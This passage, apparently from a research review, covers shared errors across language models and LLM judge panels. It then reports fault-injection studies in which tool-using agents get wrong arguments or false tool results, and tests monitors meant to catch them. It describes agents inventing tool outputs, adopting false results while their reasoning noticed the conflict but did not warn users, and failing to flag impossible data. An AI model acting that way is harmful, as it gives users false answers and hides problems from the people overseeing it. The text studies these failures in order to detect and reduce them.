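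On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than the developer for how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairing the two best models available is therefore likely to produce a pair whose wrong answers match. Better models don't necessarily share more errors in total, because they also make fewer. If the share of questions that both models get wrong falls from 10% to 3%, and the rate at which those wrong answers match rises from 60% to 74%, the models still give the same wrong answer less often, on about 2% of all questions instead of 6%. But the errors that remain are harder to catch by comparing answers.

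A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two, but a match this close suggests a common origin.

Another experiment used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it has made the same mistake. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from its own developer the most. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had missed.

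More recent models show the same pattern in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because it may be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which would count a question that only one model missed as 100%.

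The majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right on about 98%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, since the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for a user who can't tell which model is best.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

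When voters tend to make the same errors, a large panel can provide as little information as a small one. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the panel.

Score each of k judges 1 when wrong and 0 when right. Suppose each score has variance V and each pair of scores has correlation φ, which is the error correlation that the earlier formula for false agreement called ρ. The average of the k scores then has variance V(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent scores has variance V/n. Setting the two equal gives:

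effective number of votes = n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A judgment counted as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel of nine was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

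| Judges, at φ = 0.391 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.56 |

Together, the last four judges added less than a quarter of a vote. Rewording the prompt, changing the order of the labels or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them slightly more alike and lowered the figure to 1.94.

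The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, their majority was right on about 94%. Better ways of combining the real judges' votes closed very little of this 22-point gap. Weighting each judge by its accuracy added 0.2 points. The best stable result was on another dataset, where a method that infers each judge's error pattern raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Independent judges would have reached 96.3%, so the method closed 11% of the gap. Weighting the judges by how their errors correlate closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another.

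Kohli's figures also show how well dissent works as a warning.

| | All nine agree | At least one dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 319 | 681 |
| Majority right | 290 (90.9%) | 430 (63.1%) |
| Majority wrong | 29 | 251 |

Treating any dissent as a warning would catch 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but a reviewer would have to check two thirds of the cases. About 9% of the unanimous verdicts would still be wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges made errors independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. On 22 of these they split between the two wrong labels, so a warning would have appeared even though none had the right answer.

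The effective number of votes summarises only pairwise correlations. As the three-predictor example showed, these don't determine how often a whole panel fails, so those failures have to be counted directly.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen measured this co-failure rate across up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate limits what voting or routing can achieve.

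| Questions | All models wrong | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500), 67 models | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard), 67 models | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice, 52 models | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

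These rates are based on very few events, so the difference between mathematics and programming means little. The difference between the two science rows is more convincing, because the models had also answered the same 79 questions in multiple-choice form. There was no question that all the models got wrong when they had the options, but there were ten when they didn't.

Part of this difference probably comes from guessing. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a given question about one time in three million. A co-failure rate of zero on multiple-choice questions may therefore just mean that some model guessed correctly each time, which doesn't help a user who doesn't know which one. Tool-using agents mostly have to produce a value or code, so the free-answer figure is probably the better guide for them.

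The grading may also have added to the ten. Programs could check the multiple-choice answers, but a panel of five LLM judges graded the free-form ones. The judges mostly agreed, but as Kohli's panel shows, they could still have shared a mistake, such as rejecting a correct answer written in an unusual form.

Adding a model to a pool can never raise the co-failure rate, so smaller pools will tend to fail together more often. A low rate doesn't guarantee that anyone can identify the right answer. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7% of questions, while the best single model was right on 92.3%. Chen tried four routers to close this 4.4-point gap, but they gained almost nothing. One of them, an LLM that read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths, picked the same model every time.

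The Colombian questions show a similar gap. For 98.4% of them, at least one of the 15 models was right, which is 14 points above the majority vote's accuracy.

### Estimates that miss in the same direction

Models also make the same errors when the answer is a number. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody can simply look up. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered each question about 350 times. The error was the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the reference.

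For the median model, 91% of the variance in errors came from error that was the same in all its answers to a question. With a correlation of 0.906 between answers, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent answers, and averaging thirty reduced the error by only 1.7%. Answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that level, one answer from each of thirty models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

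All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explains only part of the overlap in their errors. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency, the models' average errors on each question were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

In one experiment, agents running the same model read each other's answers and revised their own. After two rounds, the spread among five agents' answers had fallen by 93%, while the error they shared had hardly changed. An operator who measured disagreement after such a debate would get far fewer warnings, even though the agents would make almost as many errors. Any disagreement score should therefore use the answers the agents gave before they saw each other's work.

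*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one. The correlation probably overstates how much the models share misconceptions. A forecasting error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so chance affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Two forecasters who rightly gave 50% to a series of coin tosses would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The paper contrasts its figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

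### Does choosing different models help?

A builder who wants fewer shared errors might start by choosing models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families. They used two kinds of linear probe, mass-mean and logistic, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The results might differ for the models' written answers.

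With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 for models from the same family, the figure used in the earlier example, to 0.26 for models from different families. False agreement, the share of false claims that both probes accepted, fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

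These averages put mixed pairs at a disadvantage because two families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. The next table leaves them out and splits false agreement into the two terms of the earlier formula, which are the overlap expected from the error rates alone and the extra overlap due to correlation.

| | Mass-mean, same family | Mass-mean, different families | Logistic, same family | Logistic, different families |
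|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Overlap from error rates | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Overlap from correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing correlation by a fifth or less has little effect on total false agreement. Even the one-point improvement with mass-mean probes disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. On average, the second probe exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

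Kohli's panel also gives little reason to choose models by developer. The two pairs of models that shared a developer had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The three highest correlations were between models from different developers, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, got a more encouraging result by measuring diversity from the models' writing. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them, both separately and in pairs. If C is the length of a text after compression, the distance between answers x and y is:

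distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two answers with similar structure compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance they could predict from versions of the same answers with the characters shuffled. The remainder depends much more on how the text is arranged than on its length or which characters it contains.

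This score predicted which models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten. Under majority vote, the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy, and 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6.

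The two studies found effects of diversity that are about the same size, although their conclusions seem to disagree. False agreement fell by 0.9 points out of 9.8 with mass-mean probes, and wrong majority answers fell by 1.3 out of 12.7, a reduction of about a tenth in each case. Gorbett and colleagues call the benefit negligible because it is small compared with the differences between pairs and absent with the other probe. Tieman and Markou saw their reduction across ten benchmarks.

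There are also two reasons to expect a somewhat more reliable benefit in the second study. First, Tieman and Markou measured how models behaved and selected the most extreme groups, whereas a family name is a crude guide to behaviour. Second, the type of answer matters, because wrong models can disagree only when a question has more than one wrong answer. Suppose three of five models choose the same wrong option. In a more diverse group, one of those three might choose a different wrong option. The false majority would then disappear, although just as many models would be wrong. The diverse groups did leave slightly more questions without a majority answer.

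Diversity gave less protection against the worst case, in which all five models give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou measured how often this happened when all five were wrong. The rate was lower in the diverse groups, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. When they required four matching answers instead of three, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer.

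When models are combined, their accuracy usually matters more than their diversity. Chen tested every trio from a set of 15 models. On a hard benchmark, a trio's majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different ones beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points. In the Fermi study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using each model by itself. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixture's error closely followed the average error of its members (a correlation of 0.98) and had almost no relation to how correlated their errors were (−0.10).

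A builder choosing a second predictor should therefore look for accurate candidates, then test them on the same labelled questions as the first predictor to see which shares the fewest errors with it. The spread from 0.5% to 29% suggests that this test could be much more useful than a rule about model families.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

All of these measurements count an answer as wrong when it differs from an answer key, which can itself be wrong. When it is, models that give the correct answer appear to share a mistake. The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, and two models are each right on 97% of questions, with independent errors. On 1,000 questions, both models will really be wrong about once. But on about 19 of the 20 questions with a wrong key, both will give the right answer and be marked wrong. Nearly all of their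 apparent shared mistakes would come from errors in the key. This could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more of their wrong answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič checked whether wrong reference answers explained the models' shared errors on the Fermi questions. They flagged a question if the models' estimates were close together but at least 1.5 powers of ten (a factor of about 30) away from the reference answer. This flagged 29 of the 529 questions, or 5.5%. Only four had a value that anyone could check independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the average error that the models shared by only 5.3%, so wrong reference answers of this kind are not the main cause of the shared error. The check could miss a wrong reference answer if the models' estimates were widely scattered or if the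 answer was off by less than a factor of 30.

When several good models agree on an answer that contradicts the answer key, the key is worth checking. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian questions. One of these referred to a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested point of doctrine. The right answer to the other two was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. At least three of the five are therefore weak evidence that the models share a misconception.

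The other rival explanation is shared difficulty, which Knight and Leveson had already raised for programs. If some questions are harder for every model, errors will be correlated even when the models have nothing else in common. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models are each wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each model's overall error rate is 25%. If their errors are independent within each kind of question, both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 20.25% of the hard ones, or 10.25% overall. If their errors were independent across all the questions, both would be wrong on only 6.25%. Shared difficulty alone therefore produces an error correlation of (0.1025 − 0.0625) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.21.

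Kohli tried to separate this effect by grouping the sentence pairs according to how much the 100 people disagreed about them. With three groups, difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. With ten groups, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. The real share may be larger, because a sentence pair can be easy for people but hard for models.

Kohli's comparison with people also suggests that differences in difficulty alone can roughly halve a panel's effective size. Ten labels drawn at random from the human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' labels. The draws were independent for each sentence pair, so the whole drop from ten votes must come from some pairs being harder than others.

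Difficulty explains why models get the same questions wrong, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. If the questions were only hard, the models should spread their answers across the wrong options. The high match rates in Kim and colleagues' data suggest a more specific cause, such as a tempting wrong option or a mistake common in training data. An operator who sees only the models' answers will miss the same errors whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A wrong answer key needs correcting, an ambiguous question needs rewriting, and a misconception shared by the models requires evidence from outside them.

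## Experiments that feed agents wrong tool calls and wrong tool results

Differences in task difficulty also make it hard to tell from an ordinary benchmark how much harm a wrong tool call does. Suppose an agent fails 80% of the tasks on which it passed a wrong argument to a tool, but only 30% of the others. The wrong arguments may have caused the extra failures, but some of those tasks may also have been so confusing that the agent would have failed them even with the right argument.

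Fault injection, deliberately putting an error into an agent's run, can distinguish between these explanations. A researcher runs the same model on the same task twice and changes one thing in the second run. The task is equally hard both times, so a difference in error rates over many pairs must come from the change or from chance. The researcher also knows what the error was and where it entered, and can trace it through to the final answer.

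### One wrong city name

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran this kind of experiment on simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Every tool except the calendar always returns the same output for the same arguments, so a program can recompute what a call to it should have returned. The agents followed a ReAct loop of tool calls and results.

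After the model wrote its first call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong value that the tool would still accept, such as another patient's number, a date 180 days off or a different city. The agent then received the result of the altered call. It could not reject the wrong argument beforehand, but it could notice that the result looked wrong and repeat the call.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in London, where the simulated temperature is 18 °C. The model correctly writes a call for London, but the software changes the city to Manchester, where it is 11 °C. The model reads the result and answers that it is 11 °C in London. Gurram's deterministic validator applies four tests to the run:

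| Test | What the validator compares | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | The tools the task requires and the calls that ran | Pass: a weather call ran |
| Parameters executed | The arguments the task requires and those the software used | Fail: the city was Manchester |
| Resulting state | The bookings, orders or deletions requested and those made | Not applicable: a weather lookup changes nothing |
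| Values in the answer | The figures in the answer and the recomputed output of the correct call | Fail: 11 °C is not London's temperature |

A run has to pass every test that applies. If the agent had called the tool again for London and reported 18 °C, the run would have passed. The validator needs a log of both the call the model wrote and the call the software ran, because a log of only the model's call would show a correct request for London.

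These injected errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, because an agent that confuses the two cities on its own has no correct call in its context to compare with the result.

### How often the error reached the answer

Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. According to the validator, 52.4% of the normal runs and 74.5% of the runs with an injected error were wrong, a rise of 22.0 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). The rise is the difference between the 286 pairs in which only the injected run was wrong and the 47 in which only the normal run was. An injected wrong argument is unlikely to help, so the 47 mostly reflect chance variation between runs, and some of the 286 probably do too.

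In 351 pairs, neither run executed a tool. The validator counts such runs as wrong, so these pairs could not show an effect. In another 376 pairs, the injected run executed at least one call and no call failed. The error rate in these pairs rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This increase is a better guide to what happens when a call with a wrong argument runs without failing, but it is weaker evidence of causation because Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the injection.

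Agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 135 of these the answer also contained values that the correct result did not support. In 39 other pairs the agent refused to answer, which counts as an error here even though refusing is much safer than reporting a wrong temperature.

Gurram also scored the same runs with older methods, which compare the final answer with a stored reference. The references only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai".

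| Scoring method | Errors, normal runs | Errors, injected runs | Change (points) | Change where calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Majority of three LLM judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge alone | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Word matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The judges missed most of the effect because they couldn't tell from a description of the task whether 11 °C was right. Taking a majority vote didn't help because all three lacked the same information, and judges tend to share errors anyway. Word matching accepts an answer that contains a word from the description, so an answer that includes "weather" can pass whatever temperature it gives. A team that relied on the three judges might have concluded that a wrong argument hardly matters.

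### Results that no tool returned

The effect varied widely between models, and the two that seemed most robust were also the least accurate. In the table, the first two columns come from normal runs and the next two from runs with an injected error.

| Model | Accuracy, validator | Accuracy, word matching | Runs with a tool call | Runs with an invented result | Rise in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
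| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 88% | 8.0% | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 86% | 10.5% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 85% | 11.0% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 99% | 0.5% | 33.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 59.5% | 18.0% | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 40% | 14.5% | 2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 5% | 38.5% | 0.6 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash made a tool call in only 5% of the runs, so there was seldom an argument to corrupt, and it looks almost immune to wrong arguments as a result. It often invented the tool's result instead of calling the tool. GPT-4o-mini had a similar problem, because many of its calls failed or never ran. In an earlier analysis, Gurram had credited Gemini with rejecting 95% of the injected errors. A robustness score therefore means little without the share of runs in which the agent used a tool.

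Across the 13 models studied, the share of runs with an invented result ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates are probably higher, because Gurram's rule for detecting invented results missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

The agent software caused many of these inventions. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the answer could contain an invented result. No tool ran in 469 of the proprietary models' injected runs, and in 462 of those the model had written a call and a final answer together. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, compared with 93.5% when it used its native format for tool calls. Gurram suggests making the model stop after each tool call, or rejecting any final answer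 that follows a call the software hasn't executed.

A tool can also keep an agent from making up facts by returning more information. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that helps choose settings for metal 3D printing. One of its tools moved out-of-range inputs back into the permitted range without reporting what that range was. The agent made up a range in 16% of the affected answers, and in none of them once the tool's output included the real range.

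### A monitor no better than chance

Gurram also tested a monitor that reads the log of a run and uses no language model. It withholds the answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. It takes about seven microseconds per run.

With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly, as scored by word matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so only about four of the 23 points came from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold.

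Even this small advantage disappeared when Gurram used the validator to score the runs. On 475 tasks, the monitor withheld 186 answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong and 86 right. Choosing 186 tasks at random would be expected to include 130 wrong ones. Some of this shortfall may be chance, because two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini get different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. The rule about numbers also withheld many good answers because it matched list numbering and parts of dates.

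The monitor could not detect the injected errors either. Its rule for failed calls fired in 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs without one, because a call for Manchester succeeds just as a call for London does. Comparing the executed arguments with the user's request would address this problem directly.

### A faulty answer key and three annotators who agreed

To check a run, the validator needs the correct calls for the task. The benchmark included an answer key, but the key contradicted the question in 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check. The program that generated the tasks had often picked a value, such as a product number or the length of a forecast, separately for the question and the key. It also did not apply conditions such as "if it is in stock" when it produced the key. Gurram therefore had the validator work out the correct calls from the question.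 The agents' accuracy in normal runs was 46.8% with this method and would have been 27.5% with the stored key.

Human labels were also unreliable. Three annotators marked 100 runs as correct or incorrect and were unanimous on 91. The validator could check 85 of the runs and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. Gurram recomputed the tool results for those 18, and the recomputed results supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two cases were ambiguous.

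In eight of the 18 disputes, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. In four, the agent rightly refused to act, for example because a calendar slot was already taken. The annotators marked these refusals wrong because the stored reference assumed the action had taken place. The annotators saw the same uninformative references as the LLM judges, so their close agreement was a false agreement, like that of five LabBridge runs that all start from the same mistranslated test name.

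The 16-to-0 score somewhat overstates how well the validator performs, because the disputes were settled using the same recomputed results that the validator relies on. This is reasonable in a simulation, where the tools define what is true, but a real weather service can be wrong. Gurram also wrote some of the validator's rules after looking at parts of the same data, although changing any one of 20 choices in those rules moved overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

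The percentages probably won't carry over to other agents. They come from simulated tools, mostly older models and one agent loop, whose prompt didn't list the arguments each tool accepts. When Gurram added the arguments to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. But the basic problem also occurs in other agents. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) fed wrong results to data-analysis agents in three widely used frameworks, and the share of tasks completed fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

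### When the tool itself returns a wrong answer

Gurram's agents received a true result for the wrong request, but Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave agents false results. They tested 14 models with three tools: a web search for answering factual questions, a sub-agent (another LLM that reports back on a delegated task) for summarizing a document, and a code executor for solving arithmetic problems.

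The adoption rate is the share of cases where the agent's final answer contained the false content. The override rate is the same share among items the model usually got right without the tool. The table gives averages for plausible errors.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 418 questions | 45 documents | 300 problems |
| Error | A former or easily confused answer | One main claim replaced by a false one | A number changed by a factor of up to two, often with its sign reversed |
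| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Agents sometimes adopted even crude errors. When the search results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. With the code executor, they adopted results that were wrong by a factor of between two and about 100 in 24.5% of runs. They were less likely to adopt a number if its sign was reversed. When the size changed only slightly, they adopted 56% of the numbers with the right sign and 15% of those with the wrong sign.

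Adopting a search result is not always a mistake. Yang and colleagues removed the right answer from every result, so further searches could not turn up contrary evidence. Trusting a recent source over memory is also usually sensible for a question such as who holds an office. It is harder to justify for facts that never change, yet the override rate on those was still 54%. All 14 models initially answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving the altered results.

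The arithmetic results are the most worrying, because the models could usually do the sums themselves. When two reasoning versions of Qwen3 adopted a wrong number, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and the correct value in 73% and 64%. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so in 7% of cases. The code executor applied the same error every time, so rerunning the code produced the same wrong number. The prompt also told the agents to use the tool, which may have made them less likely to overrule it.

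Six of the models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when it appeared in the user's message. The two set-ups differ in more than the source, since a model that has just called a tool is in the middle of a different procedure. Still, a model's tendency to reject wrong claims in a prompt is clearly a poor predictor of whether it will reject them from a tool.

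Models did worse on tasks that combined tools. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. The models got over 98% of these tasks right when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 26% with a sub-agent and 20% with web search.

Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did better than average but still adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time on 90 of the search questions. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted the false answer 33% to 40% of the time.

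### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce adoption. They first gave six models one of three instructions. The "compare" instruction was to check a result against the model's existing knowledge, "verify" was to make a different follow-up call if the two conflicted, and "disclose" was to tell the user about any conflict.

| Instruction | Adoption: search | Adoption: sub-agent | Adoption: code | Accuracy with correct results (search, sub-agent, code) |
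|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2%, 68.1%, 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9%, 63.7%, 100% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2%, 69.9%, 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3%, 66.4%, 99.9% |

Yang and colleagues recommend "Verify" because "Compare" made models less accurate when the tools were right. In search, though, nearly all of that loss came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%. The other five models hardly changed, so builders should test both instructions on the model they plan to use. The experiment may also understate the value of verification, because its follow-up searches returned altered results too, whereas with real tools a second source is sometimes right.

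Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption of false results by about four points. Training helped less. One method, which taught models to prefer answers that did not adopt a false result, lowered adoption by one to five points. Another, which trained models on examples of successful resistance, raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption from 69% to 79%.

The models' internal activations were a much clearer signal of corrupted results. A simple classifier using these activations distinguished correct code-executor results from corrupted ones with an AUROC of at least 0.993, even though the models had accepted both. Yang and colleagues then tried to use this signal by shifting the activations in the direction associated with corrupted results. A small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's rate of adopting corrupted results from 58% to 45%. The largest shift nearly eliminated adoption, but it also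 reduced accuracy with correct results from 100% to 10%.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models. Asking an agent to check each tool result did not change how often it noticed a fault, but the instruction was more general than "Verify", and Kraishan tested it on only two models. Without the instruction, agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably unrelated to the wrong value.

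### Checks that send the answer back

A check may work better if it asks the agent to revise its answer instead of withholding it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on real files, databases and a local web server, with deliberately caused faults such as time-outs, denied permissions and incomplete data. Once an error had appeared, a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed each step. Before the agent submitted its answer, code tested whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool output and, for totals and averages, whether they matched a recalculation. If the answer failed, the agent received an explanation and could revise it once.

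The share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of runs ending in a false claim fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. In an early version, an LLM decided whether an answer was made up, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Testing values in code worked better because it gave a definite result for most answers. The comparison with Gurram's monitor is rough because this one also used a language model stronger than any of the agents.

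The monitor helped least with incomplete data, which was also the most dangerous fault. When a tool returned only some of the rows, 38.3% of runs ended in a false claim, and the monitor reduced this only to 32.1%. The tests in code, without a language model for the final check, did not reduce it at all. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Recalculating the total from the same rows would not reveal the error, because it gives $32,000 again. When the tool denied access, agents admitted they had no answer in 78.1% of runs.

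Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the result caused the difference by keeping the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents made false claims in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. A tool that can't return everything should therefore return an error, or at least give the number of missing rows.

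### Whether the agent had seen contrary evidence

Relying on a wrong result after seeing evidence against it is a different failure from relying on it without such evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recorded the order of events in 1,191 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models. In one test, an airline tool confirmed a change to a reservation without making it. Looking up the reservation would have exposed the problem.

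Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. In most of these, they had not checked the reservation in time: they never looked at it in 57 runs and looked too late in 27. In the other 17, they had already seen that it was unchanged. GPT-5.6 Luna looked first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the confirmation in one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked in 30 runs and relied on the confirmation every time. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to re-read the reservation raised the number of runs that relied on the false confirmation from 76 to all 115.

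Agents sometimes made errors even after seeing contrary evidence. In another test, the software changed a booking's return date so that the return flight came before the outbound one. Both dates were in the record the agents read, but they used the impossible date in all 149 runs. A one-line deterministic rule would have caught the error. He and colleagues included a case only if they could show that contrary evidence was available, so a careful agent could have avoided these errors.

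Agents can also assume that a validator checked things it did not examine. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of 11 models noticed a spatial inconsistency in a set of records. Gemini 3 Flash had called a verification tool that did not test for such problems, and treated its approval as proof that the records were consistent. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness. The 21 language models they tested chose an altered medical guideline over the authentic one in 41% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

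Agents seem to defer less to a tool when they can do its job themselves. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), whose tests include a chemistry task, reports that models often quietly corrected outputs they could recompute, but relied on the tool almost completely when they could not. In the K₃OBr example, a language model can add up the charges and may notice if the rule checker gets them wrong. It cannot calculate the energy of a crystal structure, so it would probably accept whatever number the interatomic potential returned.

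## Scientific prediction tools compared with reference calculations and experiments

An agent that can't recompute a tool's output could run a second tool that predicts the same quantity and treat disagreement as a warning. Interatomic potentials are a good test case because agents such as Crystalyse already call them, a public leaderboard lists more than twenty, and researchers can check their predictions against quantum calculations and, less often, experiments.

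### Quantum calculations and measurements

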